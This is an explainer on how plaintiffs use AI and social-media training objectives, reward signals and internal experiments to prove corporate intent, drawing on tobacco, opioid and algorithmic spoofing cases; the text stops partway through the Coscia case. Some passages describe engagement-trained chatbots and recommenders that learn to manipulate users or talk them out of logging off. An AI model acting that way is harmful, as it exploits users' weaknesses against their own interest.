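# Training objectives and reward signals as legal evidence of developer intent

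## What a plaintiff must prove, and when intent matters

Companies that build social media feeds and AI chatbots keep detailed technical records of what they trained a system to do and how users responded. Plaintiffs in US courts now offer those records as evidence of what a company wanted or knew. In a typical dispute, a company trains a chatbot or video feed on a signal that rises with the time people spend on it. A user spends so much time there that she is harmed, and she sues. Her lawyers obtain the training record and present it to a jury. Jurors can fairly infer that the company wanted people to stay. It is harder to decide whether they may also infer that the company knew staying would hurt some people, wanted them unable to leave, or meant to trick them. Only some legal claims require proof of such knowledge or intent.

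The training objective is the quantity that engineers adjust a learning system to increase or decrease during training. For a feed, it might be the predicted number of minutes a person will watch. A reward signal is a score given to the system's outputs during training, such as a human rater's preference between two answers, a user's thumbs-up or a prediction of time spent. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Often it compares their engagement, meaning measured use such as session length, messages sent or return visits. A red-team record contains the written findings of people or programs assigned to make a system fail or cause harm, before or after release. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. It is the main way such records leave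 a company.

### Four states of mind

Suppose a firm sells a companion chatbot and trains it using predicted minutes of conversation as the reward. A student talks to it until four most mornings, stops going to classes and ends up in treatment for depression. American criminal law has clearly defined terms for what the firm's managers may have been thinking. They come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Many states have borrowed from the code, and civil courts use looser versions of the same ideas.

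Purpose means that a result is the person's "conscious object". The managers acted with purpose toward the student's compulsion if they chose the reward signal because they wanted users who could not stop. They acted with knowledge if they were aware that the harm was practically certain to follow and went ahead anyway, even if they did not want it. (In some civil claims, awareness that a danger exists is enough.) Recklessness, which California lawyers call conscious disregard, means going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk. For example, the managers would be reckless if a tester reported that the chatbot talks people out of logging off, and they read the report, believed it and released the product unchanged. Negligence does not require awareness of the risk. A firm can be negligent because nobody there looked into the matter when a careful firm would have. The Code reserves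 criminal negligence for a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, while an ordinary civil plaintiff need only prove that the firm fell short of it.

Under the Code, a prosecutor must prove the required state of mind for each material element of the offense. The same managers can therefore have purpose toward the minutes, knowledge toward the lost sleep and only negligence toward the depression. A training objective written in minutes is evidence of purpose toward minutes. It does not show a purpose to injure, though plaintiffs' lawyers are tempted to argue that it does. The absence of a wish to injure does not settle the case either, though defense lawyers are tempted to argue that it does, because a lower state of mind may be enough. Proof of a higher state satisfies a requirement for a lower one, but only for the same result.

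Knowledge is harder to prove when a firm can predict harm across many users but not to a particular student. If the firm has ten million users, and its experiment found one extra case of compulsive use per thousand, it can be practically certain of ten thousand extra cases without knowing who they will be. The commentary in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the same institute's summary of injury law, would limit the certainty test to harm to a particular victim or a small class of people in one area. Otherwise anyone who sells cars or builds skyscrapers would count as injuring people knowingly. On that view, a company's statistics are better evidence of recklessness, for which awareness of the risk is enough.

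### What each claim requires

The student could win some claims without proving what the managers knew or intended. California's leading case on product design is *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). In 1970 Ray Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader when co-workers shouted at him to jump. He did, and a falling piece of lumber seriously injured him. The Supreme Court of California reversed a verdict for the defendants and held that a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers. Under both tests, the jury judges the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct.

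The state's judges now read juries a standard instruction on the first of these tests, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), which requires no proof of the company's state of mind. Company records can still help the student. For instance, an A/B test of a gentler version of the chatbot may prove that a safer design was available. Defendants in strict liability cases often argue at the outset that software is not a "product". In a similar claim for negligent design, the jury asks whether the reasonably foreseeable harm outweighed the usefulness of the design (*CACI No. 1221. Negligence*).

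A plaintiff can claim failure to warn under strict liability or negligence, and the difference matters when a company has private data. Under *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must prove that the risk was known, or knowable in light of generally accepted scientific knowledge, when the company sold the product. California courts hold the manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in the field, regardless of what it actually knew. Under *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), the plaintiff must prove that the company "knew or reasonably should have known" of the danger. An unpublished internal result is hardly generally accepted science, but the company plainly knew about it, so the negligence claim may suit the student better.

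Consumer-protection statutes vary by state. New Mexico's matters here because the state's attorney general has taken Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to trial. Its Unfair Practices Act covers false or misleading statements "knowingly made" in a sale, as quoted in the chapter *New Mexico* in a state-by-state handbook. The state can collect civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation only from someone who broke the law "willfully", according to Counsel Stack's *New Mexico Statutes* (2026). Federal law similarly requires more proof for penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can stop a deceptive practice without proving intent, but to collect penalties for breach of one of its rules, it must prove actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances.

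Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1900. Intentional Misrepresentation* (2024), a plaintiff alleging fraud must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or made it recklessly, and intended the plaintiff to rely on it. A reward signal alone proves none of this, but it becomes useful evidence if the company has publicly said that it does not optimize for time spent.

California's *Civil Code section 3294* allows punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the plaintiff, only if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. That standard is tougher than the "more likely than not" of most civil claims. Malice includes an intent to injure, but also "despicable conduct" carried on with willful and conscious disregard of others' safety, so recklessness can be enough if the conduct is also despicable. The jury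 instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025), describes such disregard as being aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failing to avoid them. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or "managing agent" must have committed, authorized or approved the conduct.

Federal criminal fraud and civil racketeering have the most demanding intent requirements. The mail and wire fraud statutes require a scheme to defraud people of money or property, and prosecutors must prove intent to defraud beyond reasonable doubt. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) lets private plaintiffs sue over a pattern of listed crimes, including fraud, but they must prove the mental state that each underlying crime requires. RICO covers losses to "business or property", so the student could perhaps claim lost wages, but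 not compensation for the depression itself.

| Claim | State of mind the plaintiff or prosecutor must prove | Where the rule stands |
|---|---|---|
| Strict-liability design defect | None | Supreme Court of California; Judicial Council of California, No. 1203 |
| Strict-liability failure to warn | None for this defendant; the risk must have been known or knowable | Judicial Council of California, No. 1205 |
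| Negligent design | No awareness; lack of reasonable care toward foreseeable harm | Judicial Council of California, No. 1221 |
| Negligent failure to warn | Knew, or reasonably should have known, of the danger | Judicial Council of California, No. 1222 |
| Consumer deception | None under many statutes; "knowingly made" statement in New Mexico | *New Mexico* |
| Civil penalties for deception | Willfulness in New Mexico; actual or fairly implied knowledge for federal trade rules | Counsel Stack; Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 |
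| Fraud | Knowledge that the statement was false, or recklessness about its truth, plus intent that the plaintiff rely on it | Judicial Council of California, No. 1900 |
| Punitive damages in California | Intent to injure, conscious disregard with despicable conduct, or intentional deceit | *Civil Code section 3294* |
| Civil racketeering | The state that each underlying crime requires; for fraud, intent to defraud | RICO, 18 U.S.C. 1962 and 1964 |
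| Criminal fraud | Intent to defraud | 18 U.S.C. 1341 and 1343 |

### Why intent matters even where liability does not need it

Money is the obvious reason to prove willfulness. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the Unfair Practices Act. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported that the jurors counted 37,500 violations on each of two claims, one for deception and one for unconscionable trade practices. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, which won the case, reports 75,000 violations at the $5,000 maximum, or $375 million. Without willfulness, the state could still have sought court orders against Meta, but not the $375 million. Meta disagrees with the verdict and has said it will appeal.

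Punitive damages work the same way in private suits. A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a young woman known in court as K.G.M. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), the jurors awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Negligence alone could support only the first $3 million. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July and says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and can't be traced to any one app. Google said YouTube would appeal too.

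Once a plaintiff has qualified for punitive damages, the amount depends largely on how blameworthy the conduct was. California jurors may consider whether the defendant disregarded people's health, whether the conduct formed a pattern, and whether the defendant used trickery or deceit. In a case of physical harm, they may also consider whether the defendant deliberately exploited a vulnerable person. Company-wide experiments bear directly on these questions. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that evidence of harm to other people can help prove that the conduct was reprehensible, but that jurors may not use the award to punish the company for those people's injuries. So the student's lawyer may show the jury an A/B test run on a million users, but may not ask jurors to multiply the award by the number of users tested.

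Evidence of intent also changes how jurors see the rest of the case. Weighing a design's benefits against its dangers is abstract, but a message in which a manager welcomes users' inability to stop gives jurors someone to blame. Such evidence influences judges too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), drawing on the legal scholar Lauren Willis, notes that most US deceptive-practice law does not require proof of intent, yet courts treat it as a key piece of evidence.

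### Holding attention, addicting and manipulating

Lawyers and journalists often use one verb for several different intentions. ABC News wrote that the Los Angeles jury had determined that Meta designed its platforms "to hook young users without concern for their well-being". "Hook" could mean keep interested, make dependent or trick, and none of these is the same as negligence.

Intending to hold attention means wanting people to use a product longer or more often. Novelists and television producers want this too, and no general rule of law forbids it. Intending to addict means wanting people to lose control over their use, so that they carry on when they want to stop and would be better off stopping. Intending to manipulate concerns the means of influence, regardless of how much people use the product. A cigarette company can want addicted customers without hiding anything, and a website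 can trick someone into one purchase and never see that person again. In the student's case, a reward for predicted minutes is direct evidence only of an intent to hold attention. To prove an intent to addict, her lawyers would want evidence about loss of control, such as a plan to raise minutes among people who had tried to quit.

New Mexico's case against Meta illustrates the distinction between purpose, knowledge and negligence. In its briefing, the state alleges features "built to maximize engagement" that caused "foreseeable harm" to children's mental health. The first phrase describes a purpose to hold attention, and the second describes something closer to negligence toward the harm. In the same document, Attorney General Raúl Torrez alleges knowledge when he accuses Meta of building products "it knew would fuel addiction". The state does not accuse Meta in these passages of wanting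 children to be addicted.

Scholars disagree on how to define manipulation. A workable definition is influence on a person's decisions that exploits a weakness in how the person decides, that the person is not aware of, and that serves the influencer's ends. This is close to a definition by the philosopher Daniel Susser and colleagues, one of several quoted by Carroll and colleagues, who group the disagreements under incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

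Intent is the most contested of these for legal purposes. Susser and colleagues require it. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator intend to reach some aim and be reckless about how. Carroll and colleagues see problems with both requiring intent and leaving it out. They note that nobody agrees on how to measure intent in an AI system, but that a definition without it would cover a system that tried a harmful covert tactic once, by chance, while exploring. The workable definition above follows Baron's less strict view, requiring that the influencer have an aim but not that they chose the tactic used to reach it.

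A system may learn to do things its developers never intended. In Carroll and colleagues' usage, a system has an incentive to behave in some way if the behavior increases its reward in training. An incentive does not prove that the system acts on it, since training may have been too short or the data too limited. But a recommender trained on engagement, for example, might steer people into a long video series because they dislike abandoning what they have started, even if no engineer thought of that tactic. A chatbot can therefore manipulate the student without anyone at the firm having that purpose, and her case would then rest on what the staff knew, what risks they took, or how the product performed. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for safety in such cases.

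Covertness is a matter of degree. The student knows that she is talking to software, but she probably does not know that the firm trained it on minutes of use. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any rule could determine, in every context, which kinds of ignorance make influence covert. They also find harm hard to define without taking political sides, and some hidden influence is arguably good for people, such as a default setting that raises organ-donor registrations. Leaving harm out of the definition makes little difference to a plaintiff, because she has to prove her injury anyway. The European Union's AI Act covers manipulative techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behavior, which avoids part of the dispute over intent.

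### Proving intent from a company's own records

People rarely write down that they want to harm their customers, so jurors usually have to infer state of mind from conduct. They look at what managers chose to measure and reward, what warnings they received, which safer versions they rejected and why, and what they told the public at the time. Jurors may infer that people generally intend the natural consequences of their actions, but they don't have to. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell criminal jurors that the law presumes this intent.

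Deliberate ignorance gives a company little protection. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes it does not exist. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required both a belief that the fact probably exists and deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A firm that cancels its study of compulsive use when the early results look bad gives a plaintiff grounds to argue that it was willfully blind, while a firm that never thought to run the study is at most negligent.

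The judge must admit the record before jurors can infer anything from it. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a document is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The judge may still exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. If the student sues only for defective design, the firm can object that its motives are irrelevant to what the jury must decide. That objection is much weaker if she adds a claim for punitive damages.

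The rule against hearsay keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them as proof that they are true, but it gives a company limited protection against its own employees' statements. Under the federal rules, a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it, and this includes an employee's statement about a matter within the scope of the job, made while the job lasted. The provision covers a reward engineer's message about the reward signal, but probably not the engineer's guess about the marketing budget. California's rule is stricter because the company must have authorized the employee to speak for it on the subject, which generally means someone senior.

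The student has ways around the California rule. If her lawyers offer a tester's warning only to prove that the managers had received it, the hearsay rule does not apply, because the warning need not be true. The rule also does not cover numbers that a training run logs automatically, since only a person can make a "statement" in the legal sense. The firm would have to challenge those numbers on other grounds, by disputing that the log is authentic or that the software recorded the values correctly.

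## How tobacco and opioid cases drew intent from company records

Government lawyers have used companies' research files to prove intent, most thoroughly against cigarette makers, whose scientists had spent decades measuring nicotine's effects on smokers. Later, prosecutors and state attorneys general used sales records against companies that sold opioid painkillers or advised the sellers.

### The FDA's three proofs of intent

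In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. The federal drug statute covers articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", so the agency had to show that manufacturers intended nicotine's effects. The companies argued that a product's intended use depends only on the seller's claims, and they made no drug claims for cigarettes. In *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* (1996), the agency responded with three kinds of evidence, each of which it considered sufficient to show intent.

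The FDA began with what a manufacturer could foresee. By 1996 the American Psychiatric Association, the Surgeon General, the World Health Organization and others had recognized nicotine as addictive. The FDA reasoned that any reasonable manufacturer would expect cigarettes to addict people and many of them to smoke to satisfy the addiction. It quoted an 1897 Supreme Court opinion for the idea that the law presumes people intend the consequences of their acts. This is a weak form of intent, closer to negligence, and it relies on a presumption that *Sandstrom* had already barred from criminal trials.

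The FDA then looked at how smokers used the product. Major studies had found that 77% to 92% of smokers were addicted, and in one survey more than 70% of daily smokers aged 10 to 22 reported smoking to relax. A federal appeals court had already accepted that if consumers use a product predominantly for its drug effects, the FDA may infer that the maker intends those effects.

Company files were the strongest evidence of intent because they bore on what the manufacturers themselves thought. The FDA used two dictionary meanings of "intend": to have something in mind, and to design for a purpose. Under the first, it cited 16 nicotine studies that Philip Morris ran in a single year, five of them on the human brain. The company's scientists also found that rats would dose themselves with nicotine, a standard sign that a drug is addictive. In 1969 the company's vice president for research told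 the board that the drug effect of smoke ultimately explained the smoking habit.

The evidence of design concerned low-tar cigarettes. Cutting tar ordinarily cuts nicotine too, but the manufacturers worked to keep nicotine up. They used nicotine-rich blends, filters that removed a higher percentage of tar than of nicotine, and ammonia compounds that made more of the nicotine available to the smoker. A company that regarded nicotine as a by-product would have had little reason to do this. Officials at United States Tobacco, the largest maker of smokeless tobacco, had proposed products in three nicotine strengths. A vice president called one weak brand an introductory product and spoke of a "graduation process" toward stronger ones, so the company was planning for people who were not yet dependent.

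The manufacturers replied that they designed cigarettes to meet the preferences of adult smokers. The FDA answered that most smokers preferred cigarettes with enough nicotine to sustain an addiction, so meeting their preferences meant sustaining it. A chatbot company makes much the same defense when it describes minutes of use as a measure of what people want. The FDA's answer defeats that defense only if much of the demand for the chatbot comes from dependence.

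In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court decided the dispute on other grounds. Five of the nine justices assumed for the sake of argument that a company could intend drug effects without advertising them, but held that Congress had kept tobacco outside the FDA's power. If cigarettes were drugs, the FDA would have had to ban them as unsafe, yet Congress had passed several laws on the understanding that they would stay on sale. In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, the Department of Justice noted that the companies were not contesting the intent findings before the justices, so the Court had no need to weigh them. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009, according to the case summary *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* in the Tobacco Control Laws database.

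The agency narrowed part of its theory in 2021. Under a rule adopted that year, a firm's knowledge that doctors prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use does not by itself prove that the firm intends that use.

### From nicotine research to fraud

The Justice Department took a different approach in 1999, when it sued the manufacturers for civil racketeering. The underlying crimes were mail and wire fraud, so the government had to prove an intent to deceive smokers, not an intent to addict them. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury in a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, and she ruled for the government in August 2006.

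Her reasoning on addiction combined three sets of facts. The companies knew that nicotine was addictive. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in a confidential memorandum that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The companies also controlled nicotine delivery. In a later opinion on remedies, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), the judge recalled finding that they designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to "create and sustain addiction". Publicly, they denied both that nicotine was addictive and that they controlled it. Philip Morris's chief executive testified in 1997 that cigarettes were "much more like" Gummi Bears than an addictive drug.

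The companies' control of nicotine doses was evidence of fraud because they had denied it, and because executives who paid to control nicotine precisely could hardly have believed it was incidental to smoking. Controlling the dose was not itself a violation, since selling addictive cigarettes was legal.

The findings on "light" cigarettes followed the same pattern. Smokers who switch to a low-tar brand tend to puff more often, inhale more deeply or cover the ventilation holes, so they take in about as much nicotine and tar as before. The manufacturers had studied this behavior, and for a time understood it better than public health officials did, while they promoted the brands as a safer choice. On appeal, they compared light cigarettes to low-fat cookies, arguing that everyone knows eating more of them adds up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected the comparison in *United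 States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) because smokers make these adjustments largely without noticing.

The companies also lost a constitutional defense because of their intent. They argued that the First Amendment protected some of their statements, but the appeals judges wrote that this argument would have been stronger if the falsehoods had been unintentional.

In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Kessler, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, found a scheme to defraud in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. The government failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to use or sell feasible, less hazardous designs. Thousands of records about harm and addiction did not establish what the companies had decided about safer products, so a plaintiff who wants to prove that a firm rejected a safer chatbot design needs a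 record of that decision.

The remedy was also limited. The government had sought $280 billion in past profits, but the appeals court ruled during the trial that civil racketeering law does not allow a court to take them. Kessler instead ordered the companies to stop making false claims and to publish corrections.

### Whose state of mind counts

A company acts only through people, so a court has to decide whose knowledge and intentions count as the company's. The manufacturers argued in their *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants* that Kessler had made a legal error by basing intent on their "collective knowledge". On that view, she had compared what the scientists knew with what the executives said and called the mismatch fraud, without finding that any one person meant to deceive.

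The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted much of the principle but still ruled against the companies. The judges were "dubious" of a collective intent theory. To decide whether a company lied, a court must look at the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved the statement. But a judge may infer from the circumstances what those people knew.

The appeals judges then described when a court may infer that a company's chief executive or another senior official intended to deceive. Company research repeatedly points to a conclusion, such as that smoking is addictive, and internal memoranda acknowledge it. The official then publicly states the opposite. A court may draw the inference even if nobody can show that a particular memo reached the chief executive. The judges added that knowledge this widespread proves at least reckless disregard for the truth, which also satisfies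 the intent requirement.

Some of the evidence was more direct. Philip Morris's president denied on television in 1971 that smoking endangered pregnant women or their infants, two years after his vice president for research gave him contrary information. The public relations chief of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, admitted to its president that its basic position could be accused of being false or misleading. William Farone, a Philip Morris scientist for 18 years, testified that executives discussed how to respond to the evidence on disease and never disputed its validity.

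Under this rule, a plaintiff needs more than an A/B test result. Suppose an analyst at the companion chatbot firm finds that a new feature keeps some users up all night, files the finding and never mentions it again. If the chief executive later calls the product harmless, the finding and the statement together do not prove fraud. The case is much stronger if the finding went into product reviews and planning documents and the executive's senior staff discussed it. A training objective should be easier to trace to senior executives than a single experiment because it shapes the whole product, but a plaintiff must still show who chose it and what that person knew.

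### How the tobacco records became public

For decades the companies had kept these records from plaintiffs. That changed in 1994, when Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a large set of Brown & Williamson documents. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had copied thousands of pages. Brown & Williamson went to court to recover them from the university but lost, and the university put them online in 1995. In 1996 the FDA relied on newly available documents of this kind. It had declined to regulate cigarettes in the late 1970s, when it had no such evidence.

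A lawsuit that Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota filed against the manufacturers in 1994 then opened far more of the files. The companies handed over some 30 million pages in discovery but withheld many others under attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence. Because lawyers had been closely involved in the industry's science, the companies had grounds to claim privilege over research records. Kessler later devoted part of her opinion to the lawyers' role in "special projects", which the industry funded to produce favorable results and witnesses.

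The Minnesota judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, overcame the claims with the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. There were far too many documents to read one at a time, so a court-appointed lawyer sorted them into categories and examined samples. The companies objected that they were entitled to a ruling on each document. In March 1998 the judge ordered the release of about 39,000, and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. The companies settled with the state and the insurer that May for more than $6 billion, after a trial of several months and before the jury reached a verdict. (A judge in the District of Columbia applied the same exception to Meta's records in 2025.)

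The settlement required the companies to keep the documents open to the public, and Kessler's 2006 judgment extended such a duty for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. The University of California, San Francisco now hosts millions of pages in a searchable archive, as Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *Twenty Years After Racketeering Judgment and Findings* (2026) describes. A plaintiff's lawyer with no money for discovery can therefore read what cigarette makers wrote to one another in the 1960s. No comparable archive exists for the training records of AI companies.

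Philip Morris kept deleting old emails for at least two years after a court order to preserve evidence in the federal case. In response, Judge Kessler fined the company $2.75 million in 2004 and barred eleven of its executives from testifying, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

### What prescriber data added in the opioid cases

Intent was harder to prove in opioid cases than in tobacco cases. Everyone in medicine knew that opioids could be addictive, the FDA had approved them, and doctors had good reasons to prescribe them for severe pain. A company could therefore know that opioids were addictive and still sell them lawfully, so prosecutors needed specific evidence of what the sellers knew and intended.

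In the first major opioid case, the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding the painkiller OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead, and agreed to pay about $600 million. In the agreed facts, the company admitted that some supervisors and employees had promoted the drug as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. Purdue's market research helped explain why, since doctors in its 1995 focus groups had named the potential for abuse as the drug's biggest drawback. So the company knew that concern about abuse could keep doctors from prescribing OxyContin, and its sales force falsely reassured them about that risk.

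Three executives pleaded guilty at the same time, but only to a misdemeanor that does not require proof of intent. Under federal drug law, a senior officer who had the authority to prevent a violation can be guilty without having known about it, so the company's intent was a separate question from the executives' responsibility.

By Purdue's second plea, in November 2020, prosecutors could rely on data about individual doctors. Drug companies buy records of how much each doctor prescribes, and their sales managers use them to decide whom to visit and how often. Purdue admitted that it had kept marketing opioids to more than 100 health care providers whom it had good reason to believe were diverting the drugs to illegal use, while assuring the Drug Enforcement Administration that it ran an effective program against diversion. It also gave the agency prescription figures that included those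 providers' prescriptions, in order to win larger manufacturing quotas. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies, two of them conspiracies to pay kickbacks, one of which covered payments to Practice Fusion, a medical records company.

In the opioid cases, prescriber data provided evidence that companies knew about particular suspect doctors. A maker that knows only that some fraction of its pills will be abused has the kind of statistical knowledge that the Restatement's commentary discounts. But a sales manager who sends a representative back to a doctor the company suspects of running a pill mill knows which doctor is involved, roughly what is happening to the pills, and that the visit will probably lead to more of them. Sales targets then help prove purpose, at least toward the additional prescriptions, because the company rewarded its staff for getting them.

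The consulting firm McKinsey & Company had helped set those priorities. In 2013 it advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" OxyContin sales, partly by concentrating on the doctors who prescribed the most. According to prosecutors, many of those doctors were writing unsafe, ineffective or medically unnecessary prescriptions. In December 2024 McKinsey was charged with obstruction of justice and conspiracy to misbrand a controlled substance. It agreed to pay $650 million and entered a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the company keeps its terms.

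The obstruction charge came from the conduct of Martin Elling, a senior partner at McKinsey. In July 2018, as lawsuits against Purdue multiplied, he wrote to a colleague suggesting they talk with the firm's risk committee about whether they should be doing anything besides "eliminating all our documents and emails". He later pleaded guilty to destroying records. McKinsey apologized for its work for Purdue and for the actions of a former partner who deleted documents. Deleting documents once a lawsuit is foreseeable is itself evidence of state of mind, since jurors may infer that the person thought the documents would be damaging, but it does not show what the documents contained.

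### A strong record and a weak legal theory

Oklahoma's case against Johnson & Johnson failed for reasons that had little to do with the evidence. The state sued three opioid makers in 2017, settled with the other two and dropped every claim except public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a government act against interference with a right shared by the whole community. *Pain-killer*, an account by the law firm Clausen Miller, reports that the trial judge found the company's marketing false, misleading and dangerous, although its market share was 3%. Product Law Perspective's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Sets Aside $465 Million Public Nuisance Opioid Verdict* (2021) recounts that after a 33-day trial the judge ordered the company to pay $572 million toward the state's plan for dealing with the epidemic, then cut the sum to $465 million because of a calculation error. Johnson & Johnson maintained that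 its marketing had been responsible.

In *State ex rel. Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma reversed 5–1, holding that the state's nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. The majority reasoned that nuisance cases had traditionally concerned local problems with the use of land, that a manufacturer loses control of its product after the sale, and that the state's theory could leave a company liable forever. According to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021), the lone dissenter, Justice James Edmondson, thought the majority had read the statute too narrowly.

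The majority did not have to decide whether the marketing was honest. It would have ruled the same way even if the documents had been more damaging, because evidence of intent cannot prove an element that the law does not contain or extend a claim to conduct it does not cover. The state had dropped its other claims, including those in which deceptive marketing might have been the central issue. Governments suing over social media or chatbots also have to choose which claims to bring.

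### How far the comparison with nicotine goes

Plaintiffs often compare engagement to nicotine, and the FDA's three proofs are a good way to test the comparison. When a product contained a known drug, the FDA looked past the label to the product's effects and its maker's research. The agency noted that courts had given the seller's promotional claims a crucial role when a product had no known drug ingredient or effect. A video feed is closer to this kind of product than to one containing a known drug.

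Harm from engagement is harder to foresee than harm from nicotine. Scientists agreed by the 1990s that nicotine, which acts on receptors in the brain, was addictive, but time spent on a platform has no single consistent effect. In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. On average, the users became slightly happier but knew less about the news. A company that expects more engagement can therefore expect benefits for some people, harm for others and little change for many.

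The evidence on actual use is also mixed. A later paper by Allcott and colleagues, *Digital Addiction* (2022), estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This supports the idea that some demand is not simply preference, but it falls far short of the finding that most smokers are addicted, and it measures minutes rather than people. Addiction is possible without a chemical, and psychiatrists have classified compulsive gambling with the addictive disorders since 2013, but without a chemical a plaintiff has to prove dependence case by case.

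Engagement is the reward signal most like nicotine in how closely the maker can study and control it. A company that runs thousands of A/B tests can adjust its product more quickly than any cigarette maker could. But a tobacco engineer set the amount of an addictive ingredient and could predict its effect. An engineer who trains a feed on watch time chooses a goal, and the system reaches it in ways the engineer did not specify, some of them harmful. The FDA called sustained addiction an "inevitable consequence" of providing an active dose of nicotine. Compulsive use is only a possible consequence of rewarding watch time, so a plaintiff needs evidence that the company knew how often it occurred.

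The reasoning about fraud transfers more easily because it does not depend on chemistry. If a firm's staff repeatedly find that a feature makes users lose sleep, and a senior executive who would know of the work publicly denies it, a court can follow the reasoning in the tobacco appeal almost step by step. The opioid cases also show another kind of record to ask for. The companion chatbot firm might have software that flags accounts in use until four most mornings, as the student's was. If its managers saw the flagged accounts and sent them more notifications, they would resemble the sales manager who sent a representative back to a suspect doctor.

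## When the design of a program proved its maker's purpose

Cigarette makers and opioid sellers left evidence of their intentions mostly in memos, studies and sales data. Software can provide another kind of evidence, because a programmer has to spell out what a program will do and under what conditions. In three US cases between 2015 and 2020, prosecutors used a program's design to prove what the people behind it intended.

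### Coscia's decoy orders

Michael Coscia traded commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods at a set price on a later date. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted him of commodities fraud and of spoofing, which Congress had outlawed in 2010. The statute defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", so prosecutors had to prove that Coscia intended to cancel orders when he placed them.

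In *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Coscia's conviction and described one of his copper trades. His program offered five contracts for sale slightly above the market price, then posted large buy orders at three rising prices, stopping just short of his own. The orders made demand seem to have surged, and he sold his five contracts. The program then did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at a lower price while posting orders to sell 184. Once he had bought his five, it canceled the large orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

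Jeremiah Park, the programmer Coscia had hired, testified that Coscia wanted the software to act like a "decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park understood this to mean that Coscia wanted other firms' algorithms to react. He also explained that the software canceled the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), once the small order was completely filled, or as soon as another trader filled part of a large order. The last rule is the hardest to explain innocently, because a trader who wants fifty contracts and has bought ten normally still wants the other forty.

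The trading records matched Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones were. Fewer than 1% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. A compliance director at another exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate, while Coscia used two sizes and canceled them at very different rates.

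Coscia answered that his orders were real, since anyone could have traded against them and some people did. He pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The judges agreed that canceling is lawful in itself, so they looked at what each kind of order is for. A trader who places a "fill-or-kill" order, which is canceled unless the whole order can go through at once, wants it to go through. But Coscia had his software avoid completing the large orders. When investigators asked why only those orders had such rules, he said, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that limiting his risk had seemed like common sense.

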